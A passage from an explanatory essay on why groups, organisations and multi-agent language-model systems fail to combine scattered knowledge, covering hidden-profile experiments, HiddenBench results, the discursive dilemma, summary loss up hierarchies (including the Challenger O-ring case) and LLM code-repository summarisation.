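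That requires someone who can detect errors that cross the boundaries between roles. According to Seifert and Hutchins, such a person needs access to the error or signs of it, knowledge of what should have happened, attention to spare, and a suitable perspective. In the claims service, nobody has all four. The insurer's engineers can see the messages between components but don't know how the scorer treats a zero. The claims manager has a suitable perspective, since a strange payment is a problem wherever it came from, but lacks the access.

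The insurer could create something like a ship's evaluator by giving one engineer access to every message, a few weeks with each supplier and no part in running the service. This would probably work better than another list of contacts. But the engineer would have to understand the service at least in outline to do the job well, and group understanding was appealing because no single person would need to understand the service.

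## Do groups combine what their members know?

The insurer's four specialists could in principle work out together what happens to a €9,000 claim with an unreadable invoice. Psychologists have given groups roughly this kind of problem for forty years. The groups usually get it wrong, even when their members have all the facts between them and all want the right answer.

### Hidden profiles

Suppose three of the insurer's managers must choose between two fraud vendors, A and B. Seven reasons favor A and four favor B, all equally strong. All three know the four reasons for B and one of the reasons for A. Each also knows two reasons for A that the others don't.

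| | Reasons for A | Reasons for B | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each manager alone | 3 (one shared, two private) | 4 (all shared) | B |
| All three together | 7 | 4 | A |

Psychologists call this arrangement a *hidden profile*. The numbers come from an illustration by Stasser and Titus (1985). Their paper, *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, also tested the idea on students. Groups of four chose between three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, and the other two had four of each. When every member read everything, 83% of the groups chose A. Only 18% did when each member read all of A's bad points but just two of the good ones, although the members still had the full description between them.

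After discussion, support for A fell from 25% to 20% in one version of the experiment and from 21% to 17% in another. Seven of the 38 groups with scattered information chose A, but all seven included at least two members who preferred A from the start. Stasser and Titus had even warned the students that others in their group might have different information.

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, *Personality and Social Psychology Review*, 2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, with 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups whose members had all the information. If that figure compares odds, as is common in such analyses, groups that would succeed 80% of the time with full information would succeed about 33% of the time with a hidden profile.

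### Why private facts stay private

Stasser and Titus explain part of the failure by simple chance. If each of n people who know a fact mentions it with probability p, then:

probability that the fact comes up = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 0.3. Each private reason for vendor A then has a 0.3 probability of coming up, but each shared reason has a probability of about 0.66 because any of three people could mention it. On average, the managers will hear 2.6 reasons for B and 2.5 for A, even though A has nearly twice as many. In a group of ten, a shared reason would almost certainly come up, while a private one would still have a probability of 0.3. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, larger groups tend to talk longer and spend more of that time on shared information.

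People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, which makes the imbalance worse. Other causes may contribute. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* suggests that group members rate one another as more capable for mentioning things everyone knows, so someone with an unfamiliar fact has some reason to keep quiet. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* proposes that people fail to discount repetition, so the same reason heard from three colleagues can feel like three reasons.

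Memory matters a great deal to how well groups combine what their members know. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid groups according to how good their chosen candidate was, so that everyone had the same goal. The groups still did worse than guessing. In a second experiment with fewer facts to remember, members recalled enough for their groups to find the best candidate a little over 75% of the time, but the groups chose that candidate only 35% of the time. Lightle and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to members misremembering facts that only they knew, because the others could not correct these errors as they could errors about shared facts.

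This would be a serious problem for the insurer, since perhaps only one maintainer knows what a package does with blank numbers. But when members could bring their information sheets to the discussion, almost every group chose the best candidate. This result comes from only about a dozen group decisions, and the sheets listed facts in a form that was easy to add up. Still, it suggests that the insurer's specialists should bring their documentation to the meeting.

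### What helps people share

In Winquist and Larson's experiment (*Information pooling*, 1998), groups spent more time discussing shared information than unshared information, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

*Information Sharing and Team Performance*, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's 2009 meta-analysis of 72 studies, found that teams share more information when the discussion is structured, when members cooperate, and when the task has a demonstrably correct answer. Teams share less when their members differ more and when the information is more scattered, so they seem to share least when sharing would help most. The insurer's suppliers are a difficult case because they have different professions, employers and commercial interests.

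Appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option can also help. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out.

### Groups of language models

AI agents might do better, because each agent's private facts stay in its input throughout the discussion. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* with HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks.

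In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. The shared facts make two towns look attractive and reveal that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a nearby hill. Each leader also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge to the first town.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the second town.
- A fire has blocked the truck.

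Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway up the hill.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. These included GPT-4.1, several versions of GPT-5 and three versions of Gemini 2.5, all model lines first released between March and August 2025. When the facts were split among several agents, they chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% with split facts, 31 percentage points below its score with all of them. Models that did well alone didn't reliably do well in groups.

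People had similar trouble on three of the tasks, which Li and colleagues gave to 96 volunteers in groups of four:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The agents were better than people at using the facts but worse at sharing them. To check this, Li and colleagues made each agent share all its information in its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6%. In a less strict protocol, each agent spent two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarised the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty. GPT-4.1 reached 80.0% with this protocol, and Gemini-2.5-Flash rose from 17.3% to 72.7%.

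The protocol may help less on other tasks. Gemini-2.5-Flash had scored 55.0% on the full benchmark without it, so its starting score of 17.3% on these 18 tasks is surprisingly low. The 30.1% also doesn't show how often groups of agents fail in ordinary work, because Li and colleagues kept a computer-generated task only if agents nearly always failed when they had only their own facts and nearly always succeeded when they had all of them. In many real decisions, the facts that everybody knows favor the right choice.

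In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) followed this up with a program that manages the discussion. It tracks how much the agents disagree and whether the last message added anything new, then chooses which agent speaks next and what to ask it. For example, it may ask the agent that has contributed least for a new fact, or ask the agent that disagrees most to challenge the leading answer. Across 12 models, including DeepSeek-v4-Pro, average accuracy was 83% with this program, compared with 26% when agents took turns and about 70% for agents that had all the facts but didn't discuss them. Fixed rules for choosing the next request worked at least as well as a trained controller or a language model. The scores suggest that Babu and colleagues tested the program on 45 tasks and the other methods on all 65, so the comparison isn't exact. The program can also take a lot of compute,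 because it tries out the possible requests before committing to one.

More recent models have the same weakness. Siboni, Springer and Rostami (2026), in *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning*, gave HiddenBench tasks to groups of different sizes:

| | 4 agents | 32 agents | 32 agents, facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 18% | 91% |
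| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 48% | 30% | 95% |

In the last column, the agents received facts from a simple program instead of reading one another's messages. The program compared each message with the facts its sender had started with, and forwarded the original wording of any fact the message repeated. It sent each fact only to agents that lacked it, at most once per round, and left out the sender's reasoning and answer.

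In groups of 16 agents using Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, putting the senders' reasoning and answers back reduced accuracy from 88% to 44%. The program doesn't check whether a fact is true, and a single planted falsehood lowered accuracy. Accuracy also fell when larger groups needed more facts, as services with more components would.

### Why conclusions are a poor substitute for facts

Experts often report a conclusion without the details behind it, and a group can sometimes combine such conclusions correctly anyway. Suppose three sensors each report a machine's state correctly 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and the machine is as likely to be faulty as not. If all three report a fault, each report alone implies a 70% probability of a fault. Multiplying the odds from the three reports, without using the raw readings, gives (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, so the combined probability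 is about 93%.

Sharing estimates fails when the answer depends on how two facts fit together. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which connector arrived. The mix-up between euros and cents in the claims service has the same structure. If the document company and the insurer's engineers each know only their own component's unit, and think the other component is equally likely to use either, both will honestly report a 50% chance that the units match. They would learn nothing from exchanging those estimates, but could settle the question by telling each other which unit their component uses.

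Chu and Shen tested this on 60 combinations of orders and products. When agents exchanged only probabilities, the best way of combining them gave 44 correct answers. When they exchanged the specifications, all 60 answers were correct.

Groups also do better when one member asks for what it needs before another shares what it knows. In another test, one agent had an error code and a second had a manual with up to 64 entries, but the second could send only a short message. When the second agent received the code first, the group answered all 100 questions correctly. When it had to send entries without knowing which one mattered, the group answered 74 correctly. Writing the entries more compactly removed the difference, because the whole manual then fitted into the message. The package's maintainer is in the second agent's position. If asked what the package does, the maintainer might list twenty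 behaviours without mentioning the blanks, but could easily answer a direct question about them.

### When majorities contradict themselves

Even if everyone has the same facts, they may judge them differently. Suppose three reviewers assess the claims service, and all agree that it is sound if, and only if, both the document model and the payment agent are sound:

| Reviewer | Document model is sound | Payment agent is sound | Service is sound |
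|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The philosopher Philip Pettit called this the *discursive dilemma*. It also explains why the three engineers who investigated the €9,000 payment could reach opposite results depending on whether they voted on the premises or on the conclusion.

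Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem in general. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Pettit proved that no rule for combining judgments on connected questions like these can meet all four of the following conditions:

1. It works for every combination of judgments that consistent reviewers might make.
2. It treats all reviewers equally.
3. It decides each statement only by who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.
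4. Its results are complete and consistent, and include whatever follows from them.

The table is enough to prove this for three reviewers. If the rule treats all reviewers and all statements equally, its result can depend only on how many reviewers accept each statement. Two reviewers accept "the document model is sound", two accept "the payment agent is sound", and two accept "the service is not sound", so the rule must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory, and so is rejecting all three, because the group would then hold that the service is sound while denying that either component is.

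Each of the usual solutions gives up one of the conditions. The reviewers can vote on the components and deduce the verdict on the service, which treats the conclusion differently from the premises. They can vote only on the service, but then the group has no agreed reasons for its verdict. They can require more than two thirds of them to agree before accepting a statement, which prevents the contradiction in the table but may leave some questions undecided. They can let one expert decide, which gives up equality. Or they can talk until their views are similar enough to avoid the problem, though they may never reach that point.

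The choice between voting on components and voting on the service has practical consequences. Suppose each reviewer judges each component correctly 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent:

| | Vote on each component | Vote on the service |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a service with two sound components | 80% | 70% |
| Approves a service with one faulty component | 9% | 7% |

Voting on the service is more cautious, so it prevents some bad approvals but also blocks more good services. An insurer that could lose a lot of money from a faulty service might reasonably prefer this method, even though the reviewers couldn't give an agreed reason for a refusal.

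Hardly anyone can judge every component, so the natural arrangement is for specialists to judge their own parts and for the insurer to deduce the verdict. This avoids contradictions, but it relies entirely on the rule that connects the parts to the whole. The reviewers all accepted that a service with sound components is sound, and the €9,000 payment shows that they were wrong. List and Pettit's theorem is about combining judgments when everyone agrees how the questions are connected, so the insurer can't use it to check whether the connection is right.

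### Understanding borrowed from others

People may also fail to ask for missing facts because they feel they already understand. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb described invented natural phenomena to volunteers, such as a newly discovered rock that glows. They told some volunteers that scientists had fully explained the phenomenon and others that scientists had not. Neither group received an explanation, but the volunteers who were told that scientists had one rated their own understanding higher.

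The effect depended on access to the explanation, since the volunteers' ratings didn't rise when they learned that scientists had one but were keeping it secret. Sloman and Rabb infer that people don't sharply separate what they know from what they could find out from others. In further experiments in the same paper, they tested whether the volunteers were only guessing that the phenomenon must be easy to understand, and found that this didn't explain the effect.

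Rabb, Sloman and a colleague later found the same effect with public policies, in *How Others Drive Our Sense of Understanding of Policies* (2021). This supports the earlier finding, but some of the same researchers were involved, so an independent replication would be more convincing. These experiments also measured how well people felt they understood something, not what they did next.

If the effect carries over to workplaces, a good transactive memory could lead people to overestimate their own understanding. Staff at an insurer with a contact for every component and every manual on one server can easily draw on what others understand, so they may feel that they understand the service when they only know whom to call. They would then have less reason to ask the questions that bring out private facts.

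Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found in 2002 that people became less confident that they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, after trying to explain step by step how the devices work. The insurer could run a similar check fairly easily by asking its claims manager to explain how an unreadable invoice gets paid, and writing down every step at which the manager has to call someone.

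## What is lost when explanations are summarised up an organisation?

The claims manager can phone a few specialists about one unreadable invoice. The insurer's directors can't do that for each of the dozens of services they oversee, so they read summaries, which managers have often written from other summaries.

### Why organisations summarise

The economist Oliver Williamson pointed out in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) that fully occupied executives can take in information about a new unit only by giving up some detail about the old ones.

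*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) gives a more positive reason for having a hierarchy. When it is hard to find out who can solve a problem, it makes sense for ordinary workers to learn to solve the most common problems and pass the harder ones to specialists. Suppose the insurer's clerks meet 1,000 problems a week and solve 900. Specialists solve 90 of the remaining 100, and the last ten reach the head of claims. Every clerk benefits from the specialists' rare knowledge, and the head of claims doesn't have to hear about the other 990 problems.

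This only works if people recognise the problems they can't solve. The €9,000 payment looked routine at every step, so nobody would have reported it to a manager. A manager who hears nothing can't tell whether the staff have solved a problem, missed it or wrongly decided that they had solved it.

### Conclusions without their evidence

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described a subtler kind of loss, which they called *uncertainty absorption*. People draw conclusions from a body of evidence and then pass on the conclusions instead of the evidence. Whoever receives a conclusion can hardly check it and has to trust the people who drew it.

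Suppose the fraud vendor tests its scorer on 2,000 old claims and it classifies 96% of them correctly, but only 12 of the claims had a missing amount. The data scientists tell their product manager that the scorer is 96% accurate. The product manager tells the insurer that the vendor has validated it, and the insurer's risk committee sees a green tick. Nobody has lied or misheard, but nobody outside the vendor learns that the test included only 12 claims with a missing amount.

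Incentives make this worse, because managers often write the summaries that others use to judge their units. Even mild softening can have a large effect when repeated. If five managers in a row each halve an estimated risk of 1 in 100, the last one reports about 1 in 3,200.

### What survives five transmissions

Williamson tried to calculate how much control an organisation loses as it adds levels. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If that fraction is *a* between every two neighbouring levels, then in an organisation with *n* levels:

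control from top to bottom = aⁿ⁻¹

The loss includes what goes wrong with information passed up as well as instructions passed down, so applying the formula to explanations is only a small step. Six levels require five transmissions. If each retains 90% of an explanation, the top level receives 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

| Retained at each transmission | Left after five |
|---|---|
| 99% | 95% |
| 95% | 77% |
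| 90% | 59% |
| 80% | 33% |

Williamson took the idea from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, quote Williamson's account of a drawing of an owl that became a recognisable cat after eighteen people redrew it in turn. Bartlett also found that people could be satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

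The formula assumes that every transmission loses the same share and that nobody recovers anything lost earlier, so it can overstate or understate how much useful information is lost. A good editor may cut 41% of a report without removing anything a director needs, while the sentence about blank amounts may be in the 1% that a bad editor cuts.

Assuming that managers retain the same share of an explanation however many people they supervise can make flat organisations look better than they are. If each manager supervises ten people, an organisation with 100 workers needs three levels, and explanations are passed up twice. If each supervises five, it needs four levels and explanations are passed up three times, which leaves 73% of the original if managers retain 90% each time. The flatter organisation does better only if its busier managers retain more than about 85% each time.

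The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued that effective monitoring could keep errors under control. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because a copy can't be more faithful than its original. Their objection holds if each person hears only from the one below, but a manager who asks the engineers directly isn't relying on the summaries passed up.

### Summaries of summaries

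Information theory has an exact version of the point about copies, called the *data-processing inequality*. Let X be the original facts, Y a summary of them, and Z a second summary whose author used only Y. Then:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Y) is the *mutual information* between X and Y, the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. In words, a later summary cannot contain more information about the original than the earlier one did.

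Suppose a package is equally likely to do any of four things with a blank amount: keep it, reject the record, turn it into a zero or reuse the previous number. Knowing which one takes two bits. If the first author writes only that the package outputs a number, one bit is still missing, and even a skilled second author can't work out from that summary whether the package outputs a zero or reuses the previous number. The second summary may still be clearer and more useful than the first. Its author can also add information by consulting another source, in which case the inequality no longer applies.

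Interactions between units are the most likely to be lost. Suppose each detail has a 90% chance of surviving each transmission, and so a 59% chance of reaching the top after five transmissions. The €9,000 payment follows from four rules, each belonging to a different unit. If the losses are independent, the chance that all four rules reach the top is 0.59⁴, or about 12%.

The real figure would probably be lower, because people drop the details that seem unimportant to them rather than dropping details at random. To the document company, it is routine that blurred amounts are left blank. That detail matters only when combined with another unit's detail, which the company has never seen. As in a hidden profile, the directors would need to combine scattered facts, but here some of the facts are dropped before anyone meets.

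It helps to combine explanations before summarising them. If engineers from the four units met first, they could send up one sentence saying that the service pays unverified amounts when an invoice is unreadable. That sentence would have the full 59% chance of arriving, and probably more, because any manager can see why it matters.

### Rewriting and appending

An organisation that updates a summary every month can rewrite the whole text or leave the old findings as they are and add new ones. If each rewrite retains 90% of the details, a detail from January has about a 59% chance of surviving the five rewrites to June. If the author instead summarises each finding once and then leaves it alone, the January finding loses detail only in that first summary.

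*ConCise* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies the second policy to language models that answer a question through several rounds of searching. After each round, the model adds a short conclusion to a list and discards the documents. The paper uses the data-processing inequality to show that repeated rewriting can only lose information about early facts, unless later searches find those facts again.

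Appending also preserves mistakes along with facts. In one example, a model had to identify which of two film directors died first. It wrote in the first round that it couldn't tell, carried that conclusion forward, and did not revise it when later evidence arrived. The first compression was also especially likely to lose numbers, dates and lists.

In tests with up to four rounds, the method cut the model's input text by an average of 65% by the last round. Accuracy rose in five of twelve comparisons and fell or stayed the same in seven. These comparisons were with models that kept the full history, so the tests didn't measure how much better appending is than rewriting, and the case for appending over rewriting rests on the theory.

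An organisation can reduce the drawback by appending dated corrections, but readers have to notice them. The list of corrections also keeps growing, and a director will eventually ask for a summary of it.

### How a warning about Challenger changed on its way up

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, and engineers had known for years that gas sometimes damaged them.

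The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced what had happened to that knowledge. NASA's pre-flight reviews had four levels. Contractors such as Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, certified their parts at Level IV. Project managers at NASA centres (the Marshall Space Flight Center for the boosters) reviewed them at Level III. Arnold Aldrich ran the shuttle programme at Level II, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, was at Level I. According to *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Marshall alone could hold up to five successive briefings before the one at headquarters.

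Aldrich later went back through these reviews. An early one gave figures for the damage to the rings and expressed limited concern. The next review to mention the damage, in early 1985, referred to the first for technical data. Later reviews recorded only that there had been another instance and that it was not of concern. In July 1985, after worse damage, Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches. The booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived it for six flights in a row, and neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint.

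On the evening before the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at lift-off. Thiokol's engineers worried that cold rubber would seal too slowly and recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest the rings had been on any previous flight. Managers at Marshall challenged this in a long teleconference. Thiokol's managers withdrew for half an hour, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch.

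| Who | What they knew by launch |
|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers | The damage on earlier flights, the test results and their own objections |
| Marshall's booster managers | The engineers' charts, then a signed fax recommending launch |
| Marshall's director, who was outside the launch chain | Some people at Thiokol had raised a concern about cold, since resolved |
| Aldrich and Moore | Nothing about the objections |

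The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that the people who approved the launch would have done so if they had known all the facts.

Aldrich could have learned of the problem in other ways. Thiokol and Marshall had a joint team testing the seals, but it didn't report to Aldrich's office. Marshall ordered new rocket casings for tests of the joints, but got the money directly from headquarters. Aldrich testified that seeing the budget would have made it clear that something was going on. NASA also kept a log of flight anomalies, but the booster project hadn't classed damage to the rings as an anomaly. A manager who saw the tests, the spending and the gap in the log together would have had even more reason to ask about the seals.

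Some summaries went beyond omitting evidence of danger and presented it as evidence of safety. Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the same report, describes how officials reasoned about a ring that had eroded by a third of its radius. They claimed a safety factor of three because, in an experiment, rings had failed only when cut a full radius deep. As Feynman pointed out, the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so the erosion was evidence that nobody understood the joint.

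Feynman also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Challenger was on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 22% at 1 in 100 per flight, and 0.025% at 1 in 100,000.

Nothing suggests that the gap arose from managers each reducing the estimate in turn, although five managers who each divided the risk by four would produce a gap of that size. NASA officials had argued that the probability of success was necessarily close to 1 because the shuttle carried people. Feynman suggested that the officials were either trying to reassure the government that paid for the shuttle, or sincerely believed the figure and had hardly communicated with their engineers. Engineers also disagreed about the probability of a failure caused by the main engines, which those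 at Marshall estimated at 1 in 300 and those at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000.

### Was the warning suppressed?

After years of studying the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that engineers and managers had together come to accept the O-ring damage, flight by flight, as each new instance seemed only slightly worse than the last. She called this the *normalisation of deviance*. Her account differs from the familiar one, in which engineers knew the truth and managers silenced them. In her account, the managers followed NASA's rules and did not knowingly gamble with lives. The organisation's structure also hid the seriousness of the problem, partly because each level of review received less detail than the one below.

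Some of the testimony supports her. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest against the launch, said bench tests had made him comfortable with flying in normal temperatures. George Hardy of Marshall said nobody in the teleconference was restrained from speaking. Mulloy said he hadn't told Aldrich about the discussion because it was a Level III issue that had been resolved. In Garicano's terms, he thought his level had solved the problem, so he had no reason to pass it to the level above.

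But Hardy and Mulloy were defending their own conduct, and other evidence points to pressure. Boisjoly testified that he had felt obliged to prove the launch unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove a launch safe. A Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer, and the House Committee on Science and Technology blamed pressure from NASA's drive towards 24 flights a year.

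Vaughan's account seems stronger for the years before the launch, while pressure is a more plausible explanation for the final evening. The difference affects what an organisation should do, because protecting people who speak up helps if managers are suppressing warnings but does much less if honest people at every level believe the problem is under control.

### What keeps the information available

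One remedy is to attach the evidence to the conclusion. Cohen and Grinberg, in *A framework for heuristic reasoning about uncertainty*, proposed that reasoning programs should keep *endorsements*, records of the reasons for and against each hypothesis, and carry them through later inferences. Their proposal doesn't show that busy managers would read the records. A link can also point to the wrong evidence, as with Challenger, where the review in early 1985 referred back to the older, more reassuring technical data.

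Managers can also bypass the levels in between. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* reports simulations of mentoring, closer ties between superiors and subordinates, and a second hierarchy alongside the first, in organisations with three to eleven levels. These simulations rely on the assumptions of Williamson's model. The Challenger testimony is more direct evidence, though coloured by hindsight. The launch director said that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about the recommendation. Yet being able to talk to the right person isn't enough. Mulloy phoned Aldrich shortly after the teleconference, and they discussed the booster recovery ships but not the recommendation. A duty to report specific things may work better. The Presidential Commission noted that, until 1983, Level III had to report every problem with flight-critical hardware to Level II.

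Stating uncertainty helps because decision-makers who don't know how strong the evidence is have to guess, as Baruch Fischhoff argues in *Communicating Uncertainty*. Experts are sometimes reluctant to give a figure because it may seem more precise than their knowledge. When others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. The engineers' 53°F was the temperature of their coldest flight, and they didn't know at what temperature the seals would fail. Mulloy challenged it as though it were a proposed safety limit, asking whether it was logical that the system had to be at 53°F to fly. A summary that said "we have no data below 53°F, and the coldest flight had the worst leak" would have been harder to mistake for a limit.

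Some of the best evidence for using independent reviewers comes from the space shuttle programme. Successive briefings on the boosters mostly checked what the previous level had presented. For the flight software, a separate group tested the finished product as a suspicious customer would, and programmers studied the origin of every error it found. Feynman reported that such errors had turned up only about six times, and he rated the process as of the highest quality. He had no comparable programme without such a group, so we can't tell how much the group contributed to that quality. Managers had suggested cutting the tests, arguing that they were unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

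## Can language models assemble a reliable overview from many explanations?

The insurer could ask a language model to write the overview. A model can read all 400 open-source packages in a few hours, and it doesn't have a department head's motive to hide embarrassing problems. If all the explanations fitted into a single model's input, that model would also have all the information in them. On HiddenBench, single agents with all the facts did far better than groups whose members had to share them. But the explanations of a large system often don't fit, and the overview has to be short enough for a director to read, so the model still has to leave most things out.

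### Building a summary from the bottom up

Researchers have tried this mostly on code repositories, the collections of files that make up a program. They usually have a model build a *hierarchical summary*. The model summarises each function (a short piece of code that does one job), then uses those summaries to summarise each file, then each folder, and finally the whole repository.

*Agent4cs* (Tang, Sarikayak and colleagues, 2026) uses three agents to summarise code repositories folder by folder. One writes the summary of a folder. Another picks out keywords from folders two levels down, so that details can reach the summary even if the summaries in between omit them. A third criticises the draft. Tang and colleagues tested seven models on six repositories with between 1,100 and 1,750 functions each, and measured how similar each folder's summary was to the summaries of the folders inside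 it, with 1 being a perfect match. With GPT-5, similarity fell from 0.86 at the deepest level to 0.70 at the top. GPT-5 also wrote about 200 words at every level, so its overview of a whole repository was about as long as its summary of one small folder.

A high similarity score doesn't show that a summary is accurate. "The package keeps blank amounts" and "the package turns blank amounts into zeros" contradict each other, but they would probably get a high similarity score because they are about the same thing. Tang and colleagues had no correct folder summaries to compare with, since nobody had written any. Three software developers rated some of the summaries of individual code files, but none of the folder summaries.

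Folders may also be a poor way to divide a program. In a healthcare program called iTrust, one folder contains 45 of the 137 files, and a summary of that folder was nearly a list of everything the program does. *RepoSummary* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore groups code by what it does for the user. The tool summarises each function, clusters functions that call one another or have similar summaries, and has a model describe each cluster as a feature, such as retrieving a user's messages. Each feature is linked to the code that implements it.

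The tool's results were compared with human-written documentation for three programs. With GPT-4o mini, the tool fully covered 71.1% of the documented features, compared with 61.2% for the best earlier method. It also found 53.0% of the documented links between features and files, compared with 29.9%. With Claude 3, its advantage in feature coverage shrank to about one percentage point. Only about a quarter of the links the tool produced matched the documentation, so a developer who followed them would often end up in the wrong file.

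Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the documentation would help developers, though no developers took part. For each of 26 past code changes, a program found the three features most similar to the description of the change, then checked how much of the changed code their links led to. The average was 62%.

Part of an overview can be built without a language model. In *Repository Intelligence Graph*, Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai (2026) extract a map of a repository from the files that specify how to build and test it. The map shows components, tests, outside packages and the dependencies among them. Each entry points to its evidence, and the extraction program omits anything it can't establish or marks it as unknown. Extraction is automated only for the CMake build system, so Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai made the other maps by hand.

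They then asked three commercial coding agents (Claude Code, Cursor and Codex) thirty questions about each of eight repositories, seven of which they had made up for the purpose. The map raised the agents' scores by an average of 12.2% relative to their scores without it, and cut their time by 53.9%. The agents had often got the structure wrong without the map, but their remaining mistakes with it tended to be bad reasoning about the correct structure.

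These questions come closer to testing knowledge of the whole than similarity scores do. But they are about how the parts connect, and AI agents answered them. None of the three studies had a person read an overview and then try to predict what the software would do.

A map like this would show the insurer that a package sits between the document model and the fraud scorer. A summary of that package's functions might well mention that it turns blanks into zeros. A 200-word summary of 400 packages would be much less likely to mention it.

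### Distorted facts and missing ones

Repeated rewriting can change facts as well as lose them. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English texts into other languages and back a hundred times. One news item began by reporting that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his lorry and wrecked a passing car. In the last version, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a large rock hit it. In the most complicated chain, with two models and four intermediate languages, only about 5% of the facts survived ten rounds. Rephrasing the text in English caused losses too.

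The models had seven to nine billion parameters, so these rates are weak evidence about today's leading models. A repository also has perhaps ten levels of folders, not a hundred. The remedies seem more likely to carry over. When Mohamed and colleagues almost eliminated randomness in the model's output, the text lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. Strict instructions not to add, omit or modify anything also helped, but a model writing a summary can't follow them. The data-processing inequality also implies that a later level can't restore what an earlier one dropped unless the model goes back to the code.

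Omissions are harder to notice than distortions. Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026), in *SAUCE*, had GPT-4o summarise phone calls in Arabic, Spanish, Mandarin and Russian, working either from human translations or from automatic transcripts and translations full of errors. They measured two things:

- *faithfulness*, here the share of facts in the summary that the call supports;
- *coverage*, the share of important facts from the call that appear in the summary.

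With the faulty text, faithfulness stayed above 90% while coverage fell by nearly half. GPT-4o's summaries were vaguer. For one call, "health, family, and home renovations" became "various personal and familial updates", which is also true. The summaries also lost connections between facts. The summary of the human translation linked one man's postponed operation to someone else's bad reaction to antibiotics, while the summary of the faulty text mentioned only the operation.

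The 90% figure is probably too high. Sung and colleagues use a small language model to decide whether the call supports a fact. When they tested the model on statements that people had already labelled, and let it search the whole call, it rejected only 39.7% of the unsupported statements, though some of the labels seem to be wrong.

Documentation for AI components can be patchy. A language model working from it might write that the claims service "extracts invoice data and screens each claim for fraud before payment". That sentence would be true, but it would not help anyone predict the €9,000 payment.

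### When one model explains every component

A hierarchy of managers contains different people, whereas the insurer would probably use one model for everything. Suppose this model has a 10% chance of leaving out the crucial rule when it explains a component. If the omissions are independent, the probability that its explanations include all four rules behind the €9,000 payment is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If it always omits either all four or none, the probability is 90%, so shared errors can make a first draft more likely to be complete.

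If a second model checks the draft but has the same blind spots as the first, it will miss the same errors, and people will trust the draft more even though it is no more reliable.

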